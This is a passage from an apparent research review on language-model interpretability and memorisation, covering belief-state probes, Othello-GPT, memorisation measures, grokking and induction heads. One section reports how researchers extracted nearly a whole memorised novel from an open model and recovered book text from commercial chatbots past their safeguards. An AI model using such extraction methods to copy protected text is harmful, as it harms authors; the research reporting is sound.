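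*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of coin tosses, which are an unusual use of a language model. Llama 3.1 answered the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, which violates the martingale property, and then settled. Putting a few independently generated answers into the prompt removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues point out that stable averages are necessary for the property but don't prove it. They suggest that the earlier answers give the model information about its own uncertainty. However, copying the mix of earlier answers would have much the same effect. A model can also be coherent in this sense and still be wrong about the question.

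*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same principle to written reasoning. It tests whether a model's initial confidence in a claim predicts whether reasoning will raise or lower that confidence. A Bayesian's initial confidence should not predict this, because it should already account for any predictable change. If high initial confidence predicts a further rise, the reasoning tends to entrench the model's initial opinion.

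Transformers can come very close to exact inference when researchers train them for it. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes tests in which every sequence uses a new hidden rule, so memorising rules does not help. One kind of rule pairs each input symbol with a different output symbol. If there are 20 symbols and the network has seen 12 pairs, eight outputs remain for a new input, so a correct prediction has an entropy of exactly 3 bits. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) extends such tests to choosing between classes of rules. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.009 to 0.12 bits of the exact entropy, provided that its internal representations could express the regularity. These results show what the architecture can do after suitable training, but not that pretraining on web text produces the same ability.

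### Belief states inside a network

All these tests compare outputs. To look for inference inside a network, researchers need to know what an ideal observer would believe at every point in the text. Consider a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 1, it is either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to a random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the second digit is also 1, it can't be the fixed 0, so it must be the random digit, and the next digit is certainly 0.

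The observer's probabilities for the hidden states form a belief state. In general, if η is the row of current probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief after seeing x is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾).

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is therefore a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The belief states Mess3 can produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Because theory determines the fractal's shape in advance, it is a demanding prediction about what a trained network should contain.

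The researchers trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers (64 in this model) that each layer reads and adds to. For every input, they also calculated the ideal belief state, which consists of three probabilities. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that came closest to those probabilities. Plotting these sums reproduced the fractal.

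Regression can find patterns by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it appeared when they fitted the regression to only 20% of the data and plotted the rest. When they assigned the belief states to the wrong inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

A second experiment used a process with 36 belief states to test whether the network retains more than it needs to predict the next token. Many of these states give the same probabilities for the next token and differ only in their predictions for later tokens. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The information about belief states was spread across the layers and could not be recovered from any single one. A network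 trained only to predict the next token still benefits from keeping these distinctions, because they affect its predictions for later tokens.

Shai and colleagues note that they did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Regression shows that the information is present in a simple form, but a causal test would have to change that information and observe the effect on the predictions. Their processes had at most five hidden states, while an exact belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a residual stream has. Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences, so a network can at best recover the distinctions that affect the text. Bender and Koller's objection could therefore still apply. The octopus on the telegraph cable might infer that some hidden condition makes cries for help more likely without learning that the condition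 is a bear.

Two later papers move closer to natural language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) generates text by steering a language model's internal features through eight hidden states, then trains a second model on that text. Regression on the second model's residual stream recovered the belief state, although it was noisier than an ideal observer's. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for triangle-like structures of this kind in an ordinary pretrained model, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Of 13 candidate groups of features, three passed the main test on inputs near the corners, and none of the control groups did. The paper leaves open whether models represent hidden variables of real language, such as topic or type of discourse, in this way.

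### Game boards, streets and orbits

In a board game, researchers know the hidden state exactly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. The network never saw a board or the rules. After training on millions of randomly generated games, it predicted an illegal move only about once in 10,000 predictions. When the researchers left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the network was almost as accurate on games that began with that move, so it had not simply memorised games.

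They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the network's activations. The probes were wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for probes trained on an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later showed that a linear probe is enough if it labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out that any efficient predictor of a complex process will contain variables that correlate with it, so a probe's success does not show that the network uses the board representation. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by editing the activations so that the probe read one disc as having changed colour. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board, even for positions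 that no legal game can reach. This shows that the network uses the board representation to choose moves, but not that the representation is equally reliable in every position, or that language models form similar representations of the world outside a game.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for inconsistencies in the outputs instead. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The transformers almost always proposed possible turns and usually found a valid route, but they often failed two tests of consistency. One tested whether they allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same junction, given the same destination. The other tested whether they allowed different sets of continuations after routes to different junctions. A map reconstructed from their directions contained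 streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy in one test fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

Such a test can show that a network's answers don't fit a single map, but it can't show what is wrong inside the network, which may contain a good map of some districts and poor rules of thumb for others. Results also depend on the training data. In the same paper, an Othello network trained on random games did far better on the consistency tests than one trained on championship games, perhaps because random play covers many more positions.

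In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer had learned Newton's law of gravitation from the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. The transformer learned to predict the paths accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law, since the force depends only on the masses and the distance between them. But its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them were not Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

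This method reveals which rules a network adopts most readily when it learns a related task, but a failure does not prove that all the necessary information is missing. Predicting orbits also may not require a law of force. Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them. Training on paths alone does little to favour Newton's description over another that predicts equally well. A model is therefore likely to infer the process behind its data only to the extent that failing to do so increases its training error.

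Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, expects mixed results like these to be typical. Freeborn argues that networks often capture real regularities, but in locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles. The paper also separates the question of whether a language model understands language from whether that gives it an understanding of the world. Experiments on boards, streets and orbits avoid the first question because the sequences map directly onto a known system. For ordinary text, researchers would have to show both that a model tracks what a passage describes and that its description corresponds to something outside the text.

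## How much a model memorises and how much it learns as general patterns

A model that has learned a rule and a model that has stored the examples can give the same answers on their training text. A model that mostly combines stored sequences should need to keep a great deal of particular text to answer well, while one that has inferred rules or hidden causes could discard most of it. Telling them apart requires a measure of memorisation. The most obvious measure is whether a model can reproduce a passage, but this is unreliable on its own.

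### When reproducing a text is evidence of memorisation

A model that completes "4,817 + 2,956 =" with "7,773" may never have seen that sum. Even if the sum was in its training data, the correct answer doesn't show that the model memorised it, because any model that can add would give the same answer. A model shows evidence of memorisation when it gives a text a higher probability than general patterns can explain, so a test for memorisation needs an estimate of the probability that those patterns alone would produce.

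Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, get this estimate from similar texts that the model cannot have seen. They tested the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose training data are public, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Half came from entries dated before the training data ended in December 2023, and half from entries dated 2024. The model received the first 50 tokens of each passage and continued the text by greedy decoding.

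| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced exactly | False-positive rate, from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About 24% of the apparent memorisation at ten tokens could be ordinary prediction, compared with almost none at 50 tokens. The one supposedly unseen passage that the model reproduced at 50 tokens turned out to be in the training data.

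Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no for each passage. A finer test uses the probability that the model gives to the whole continuation and ranks it among the probabilities for N unseen texts:

p = (1 + number of unseen texts with at least the same probability) / (N + 1).

If the tested text were also unseen, every rank would be equally likely, so a p-value of 0.1% or less would occur in at most one in a thousand tests. At about this false-positive rate, the researchers attributed 2.64% of 50-token continuations and 1.06% of ten-token continuations to memorisation. These are minimum figures, because a prompt can fail to draw out text the model has memorised.

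The comparison also shows that some methods can count text as memorised when the model could not have seen it in training. One earlier method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation, and counts success as memorisation. It succeeded with Llama 2 on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after that model was trained.

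### Counting memorised bits

Morris and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, measure memorisation in bits. They separate what a model knows about the process that generated its data, which they call generalisation, from what it knows about the particular dataset, which they call unintended memorisation. A reference model stands in for knowledge of the general process. For a text x,

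unintended memorisation = log₂ p_model(x) − log₂ p_reference(x),

or zero if the difference is negative. This is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond those that the reference model already saves.

An artificial language makes the definition concrete, because its general patterns are known exactly. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses one with 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence has one word from each of five categories in a fixed order, with a word from the sixth at the beginning or the end. That allows two million sentences, so someone who knows the grammar needs log₂ 2,000,000 ≈ 20.9 bits to specify one. Guessing uniformly among all 60 words at each position takes 35.4 bits, so learning the grammar can save at most 14.5 bits. If a model needs only 12 bits for a sentence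 from its training data, it has memorised the other 8.9 bits.

Nobody knows the true process that generates ordinary text, so the measured amount of memorisation depends on the reference model. A weak reference model would make some general knowledge look like memorisation. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on random strings to measure their capacity. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so the best reference is a uniform guess, and every bit a trained model saves relative to it is a memorised bit. As the amount of random data grows, the total saving rises until the model reaches its capacity. Across the study, they trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

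At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens. A typical trained model needs nearly 13 fewer bits to encode each token than a uniform guess would. Each bit of capacity therefore has to help predict thousands of tokens on average. Some of this reuse may come from passages that occur many times in the data, but storing separate passages that each occur once could not reduce the number of bits by this much.

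Other measurements of capacity are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* puts it at 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, counting facts such as the capital of the United States. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found about 0.785 bits per parameter for small two-layer transformers that learned random labels. They were studying grokking, a late jump from memorised answers to correct answers on unseen cases. These studies differ in network design, training and the kind of information they count, so the 3.6 figure does not apply to every model. With Song and Ye's figure, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold about 0.0004 bits per training token, which strengthens the conclusion about averages.

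### Why the average misleads

A model uses more of its capacity on some texts than on others. At a typical loss of 2.9 bits per token, storing a novel of 100,000 tokens takes 290,000 bits, or about one hundred-thousandth of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model could store many novels completely and still memorise close to zero bits per training token on average.

Models are much more likely to reproduce a passage that occurs many times in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) prompted two models with passages from one of their training collections and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens. They did so in less than 1% of attempts for passages that occurred once, and in 45% to 49% for passages that occurred ten times or more, although only 26 passages were in the second group. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong,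 Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers reduced the amount of memorised text that models produced by a factor of ten by removing duplicates from the training data.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation in each of 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers used for training. They took a 100-token passage starting at about every tenth character, gave a model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce the other 50 exactly. This is the product of 50 per-token probabilities, so it is tiny unless almost all of them are high. Even at 90% per token it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was above 0.1%. In recent books that the models could not have seen,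 no passage came anywhere near that threshold, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel and of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, is covered by continuations that a model would produce with at least the stated probability. All three models were trained on Books3.

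| Model | Harry Potter, at least 1% | Harry Potter, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*. The heavily memorised books were often popular, and models from different companies tended to memorise the same famous passages, probably because websites quote them. Size and popularity do not fully explain memorisation, since Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while Qwen 2.5, a model of similar size, had memorised about 6%.

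The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few characters of the Harry Potter novel, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from there. They used a search method that keeps several likely continuations at each step, and inserted chapter headings wherever the output would otherwise have ended. The model produced the whole 304-page book almost word for word, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Commercial chatbots have safeguards against such copying, but *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering large parts of some books from them. Most attempts yielded 10% of a book or less.

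A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically get out of it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books in Llama's training data with later books by the same authors, after removing quotations from older works, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel. The most predictable remaining passage in each later book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Judged against these later books, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts per passage would reproduce only 12.3% of the book exactly. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. The researchers therefore use the term "extractable memorization" only for text that is both memorised and obtainable within a realistic number of attempts.

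### Why low error may require memorising rare cases

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that a learner sometimes has to memorise single examples to achieve a low error. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare but together common. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 rare kinds each make up one in 10,000 cases, or 10% together, and that the common cases don't help to predict them. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 368 of the rare kinds will occur exactly once. A learner that ignores anything it has seen only once can only guess on these kinds, which make up about 3.7% of new cases.

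The learner usually can't tell whether a lone example represents a rare kind or is a mistake. If enough lone examples are useful, the best policy is to memorise them all, including the mistakes. This could explain why networks that generalise well also fit wrong labels.

Feldman's argument explains why a model would memorise a rare fact, such as where a little-known chemist was born, but not why it would memorise the text of a novel word for word. Repetition is a separate reason for memorising text, because a memorised passage lowers the training loss each time it recurs.

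Rare skills raise a different problem, since a model can learn a general rule for them if it has room. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied networks that learn several tasks at once, each requiring a number of internal features. In their simplified setting, the value of a feature to the network is

frequency of the task × strength of the feature within the task,

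and a network with room for N features ends up with the N most valuable ones. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the strengths of each task's features are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The best feature of the rare task is worth 0.05, so a network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. A network with room for five begins to learn it.

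A small network could learn a rare task if it had nothing else to learn, but training on common tasks keeps overwriting what it has learned. In experiments that withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time, small networks improved a little each time the task returned and lost the gain before it next appeared. Larger networks kept more of the gain and built on it. When OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters were trained on ordinary text mixed with newly invented tasks, only the larger ones learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. A larger model can therefore learn more general skills as well as store more text.

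### Which comes first in training

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on more and more data "memorize until their capacity fills", after which unintended memorisation falls and generalisation begins. A plausible reason is that a full model can reduce its loss further only by using the same parameters for many examples. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott read this as a claim that learning starts with memorising, but in their experiments with the artificial language, generalisation came before memorisation.

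Early in training, the number of bits that Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott's models needed fell equally for training sentences and new ones, towards the 20.9 bits that the grammar allows. The smallest model stayed near this value. The two larger models later fell below it on training sentences and got worse on new ones, so they generalised first and memorised afterwards. This result and that of Morris and colleagues can both be correct, because Morris and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of data, while Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott followed individual models for up to a million training steps on a fixed dataset.

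Song and Ye's results also count against the idea that a model generalises only once it has run out of room. They trained transformers on division modulo a prime, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise the training set, but generalised without any delay. The researchers suggest that speed matters as well as capacity. In their experiments, the time needed to memorise random labels was roughly

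12.07 × exp(11.11 f) passes through the data,

where f is the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill. At f = 0.1 this is about 37 passes, and at f = 0.4 about 1,030. A small model memorises slowly because the data would fill more of its capacity, so it may find the rule first.

In pretraining on natural text, models do not cleanly memorise first and generalise later, or the reverse. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined saved versions of the Pythia models. They counted a sequence as memorised if a finished model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on memorised sequences separated from the loss on comparable sequences in less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model predicted more than 80% of the memorised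 sequences' tokens correctly, and its scores on a grammar test levelled off at about the same time. Much of the memorisation happened while the model was still learning basic grammar.

The researchers also explain why some sequences need repetition and others don't. For memorised sequences that occurred more than five times, the parameter updates from other text tended to undo what the model had learned, and repeated exposure restored it. For those that occurred five times or fewer, the other updates had little effect, so the model retained the sequence without repetition. This analysis used 32 sequences of each type and reconstructed the updates from saved models, so it describes only average tendencies.

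### Tracing answers to training documents

A model can store a passage without using it to answer a question. To test directly whether a document affects an answer, researchers would have to remove it, retrain the model and see how the answer changes, but doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the effect with influence functions in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. An influence function compares the direction in which a document pushes the parameters with the direction that would make the answer more likely, and corrects for how the loss curves around the trained parameters.

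"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

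The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often showed how to solve that type of problem, in formulas or code. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that had different numbers, whereas the influential documents for factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next. Individual documents also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones. This is what one would expect if the models had learned a procedure from many examples instead of looking up results. The evidence covers only easy problems that the models could already solve reliably, and the 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data. The influence scores are also approximations that leave out some of the network's parameters.

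Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, reached a similar conclusion by counting how often pairs of related phrases from questions and answers occurred in the same training document. They then measured how closely these counts predicted the probabilities that Pythia models gave to the answers. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for a broad test of school and university subjects, and insignificant for translation. Larger models showed a stronger correlation for trivia, but as they improved at translation and reasoning, their output became more novel.

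A correlation with frequency in the training data is weaker evidence of memorisation than a page reproduced from that data, because common topics also provide more examples from which to learn a rule. The Pythia models also solved fewer than 5% of the mathematical word problems in the study, so those results provide little evidence about successful reasoning. Ruis and colleagues' experiment provides more, because their models solved at least 80% of comparable problems.

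Another approach is to change the question slightly and measure how much worse the answer gets. A memorised answer should fail abruptly when the wording no longer matches, while an answer based on a general pattern should be more stable. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to eight models for computer code. The models were fairly robust when summarising code, with sensitivity scores below 0.3, but scored 0.4 to 0.7 when writing software tests. Researchers have often suspected that models know the answers to Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs, from their training data, yet its scores of 0.2 to 0.4 were lower than the 0.5 to 0.8 for other collections of bugs to repair. A high score can also mean that a model never learned the task properly. A low score shows only that the model's answers do not depend on the exact wording of the problems,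 which it may still have seen in training.

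## How small networks move from memorised answers to a rule

Testing a model with altered questions gives only indirect evidence that it has learned a rule. In a very small network, researchers can sometimes find the rule in the parameters and trace how it formed during training. Much of this work concerns grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, late in training, abruptly starts answering unseen cases correctly.

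### The grokking experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of mathematical operations, a task they compare to solving a sudoku. One table was division modulo 97, which works like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. On this clock, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 49 comes after 48. The researchers trained it on a random half of the table's 9,312 entries and tested it on the other half.

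The network answered nearly all the training questions correctly in under 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, it was still hardly better than chance on the other half of the questions, which it had not been trained on. Then it began to improve, and after nearly a million steps it answered almost all of those correctly too. Anyone who had stopped training at 10,000 steps would have concluded that it could only memorise.

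The delay depends on the amount of training data. For one table, when the training set was between 25% and 30% of all entries, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose together. On some tables, the networks never generalised in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, this was true even when they were trained on 95% of the entries.

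### Addition by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The transformer converts each number to an angle, adds the angles and converts the result back to a number.

An ordinary 12-hour clock shows the method with small numbers. Each hour is 30°, so 4 is 120° and 9 is 270°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.50 and 0.87 for 4, and 0 and −1 for 9. If a and b are the two angles, trigonometric identities give the cosine and sine of their sum:

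cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = (−0.50 × 0) − (0.87 × −1) = 0.87

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (0.87 × 0) + (−0.50 × −1) = 0.50

These values belong to 30°, or one o'clock, which is where 4 + 9 ends up. To find this answer, the network gives every candidate angle c the score

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c.

One o'clock scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and seven o'clock on the opposite side scores −1.

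With 113 numbers and a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 for a confident choice. The trained network solved this by combining frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, adding 1 to a number turns its angle by k/113 of a full circle. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, its total score is 1.40, compared with 5 for the right answer.

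A formula containing only these five waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. To check that the network depends on them, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the computation, a method called ablation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, whereas deleting all the others lowered it by 70%. In the layer before the output, the researchers deleted just the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies. The loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing.

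### A gradual change behind a sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much the network relied on them at each point in training. For example, they deleted the five frequencies and recorded how much worse the network did on its training questions.

For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised answers and did not use the frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, deleting the frequencies harmed its performance more and more, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The network was building a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation, but its memorised answers still interfered with its results on new pairs. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorising parts shrank and test accuracy jumped. These measurements require the finished network's frequencies,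 so researchers can use them to explain a jump afterwards but could not have used them to predict its timing.

### Why the rule replaces the memorised answers

A network that already answers every training question correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. If only two answers compete, increasing the right one's lead in score from 3 to 6 lowers the loss from 0.049 to 0.002. Larger weights, as the parameters that multiply signals are called, produce larger leads. Most grokking experiments also use weight decay, which penalises large weights:

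total loss = cross-entropy loss + (α/2) × sum of squared weights,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that training therefore ends up with whichever solution achieves the same lead with smaller weights. A rule for addition needs no extra weight when the training set grows, but a memorising network needs more for nearly every added pair. Above some critical amount of data, the rule is cheaper. The network memorises first only because it can learn to do so faster.

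Varma and colleagues tested both halves of this claim. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights for the same lead as the dataset grew, while networks that used the wave algorithm did not. The theory also predicted that a network would lose a rule it had already learned if it was trained further on too small a part of the same data. When they tried this, test accuracy fell from perfect to nearly zero. The dataset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, also as predicted. With very little data, a preference for small weights favours memorised answers, so the preference for simple solutions does not always produce generalisation.

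Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step run did not use it. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) investigates why networks without weight decay often fail to grok. Once such a network has fitted its training data, most of each update only scales up all its scores, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Eventually the right answer's lead is so large that the computer rounds the loss to exactly zero, and learning stops. The researchers replaced the formula that turns scores into probabilities with one that avoids this rounding, and networks then grokked without weight decay, even as their weights grew substantially. When the researchers instead removed the scaling part of each update, the networks generalised quickly.

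*When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking while the weights grow, so grokking does not require them to shrink. Varma and colleagues had already called their account incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself favours the same solutions, but more weakly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slow.

Song and Ye's account also requires memorising to be faster than learning the rule. To test this, they compared each network's memorisation time with the time it took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen division problems. Larger networks did both faster, but memorisation sped up more, so only the larger ones memorised first and grokked.

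Across ten prime moduli, the network size at which the two times crossed was closely related to the size at which grokking became consistent (rank correlation 0.99), although grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. Larger primes have larger tables, which take longer to memorise. Song and Ye's fitted formulas implied that no network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. The actual limit was somewhat higher, with five cases at 173, 181 and 191 and none at 193, 197 or 199. These timings support the idea of a race between the two solutions, but they don't explain why the rule eventually replaces the memorised answers.

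### Different algorithms for the same task

A network can reach perfect accuracy on modular addition without using the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call that algorithm the Clock, because it adds angles around a circle. Some of their networks used a different algorithm, the Pizza, which places the numbers on the same circle but takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies on the line from two o'clock to eight o'clock, and so does the halfway point of every other pair that adds up to 4, such as 12 and 4. Each sum has its own line, like a cut through a pizza, so the network can determine the sum from the line that the halfway point lies on.

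The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The networks avoided this problem by using several circles with different frequencies. In one network, a single circle gave 33% accuracy, three gave 91% and six gave 100%.

The Clock requires multiplication, which a transformer's attention can perform, while the Pizza requires only absolute values. Networks tended to learn the Clock when attention played a large part in them and the Pizza when it played a small part. Many learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% of the four-layer ones arranged the numbers in circles at all, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out what the others were doing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for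 a more abstract procedure that the different solutions share.

Perfect answers on unseen pairs therefore show that a network has learned some correct rule, but not which one. This makes no practical difference for a finite addition table, where all correct rules give the same answers, but it can matter on tasks with open-ended inputs.

### Induction heads

Researchers have also found a simple general rule inside language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit that continues repeated patterns. It consists of two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again. If we treat each word as one token, the circuit works in two steps:

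1. A head in an early layer adds to each position information about the token before it. The position of "Dursley" now contains the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. At the new "Mrs", a head in a later layer gives most of its weight to positions that followed an earlier "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and raises the probability of that word. This second head is the induction head.

The circuit works for any tokens, including random sequences that never occurred in training, so it is not a table of remembered phrases. Olsson and colleagues named it after inductive reasoning because it predicts that what followed a token before will follow it again. This rule can cause errors when something new follows the token. When the circuit formed, a model became better at predicting the later mentions of "The Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs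 Potter", because "Mrs" had so far come only before "Dursley".

The circuit appeared suddenly in every model with more than one layer, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Before then, their loss on the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 nats lower than on the 50th. The difference rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. Olsson and colleagues use this difference to measure in-context learning, in a broader sense than learning a task from examples.

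The researchers also have causal evidence. Neither change occurred in one-layer models, which can't combine two heads in sequence. When they altered the design so that each position could carry information about the token before it, in-context learning improved in one-layer models too. In small models with only attention layers, deleting the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, and both changes could result from something more general, such as learning to combine layers.

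Two later papers study why the circuit forms so abruptly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) identify three smaller circuits whose interaction causes the abrupt change. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) show for a simplified transformer that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

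### Measuring stages with singular learning theory

Nanda and colleagues needed to know the final algorithm before they could follow its development. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, offers a way to look for stages without that knowledge. It measures how precisely the parameters have to be set. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε gets smaller, this volume shrinks roughly as

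V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

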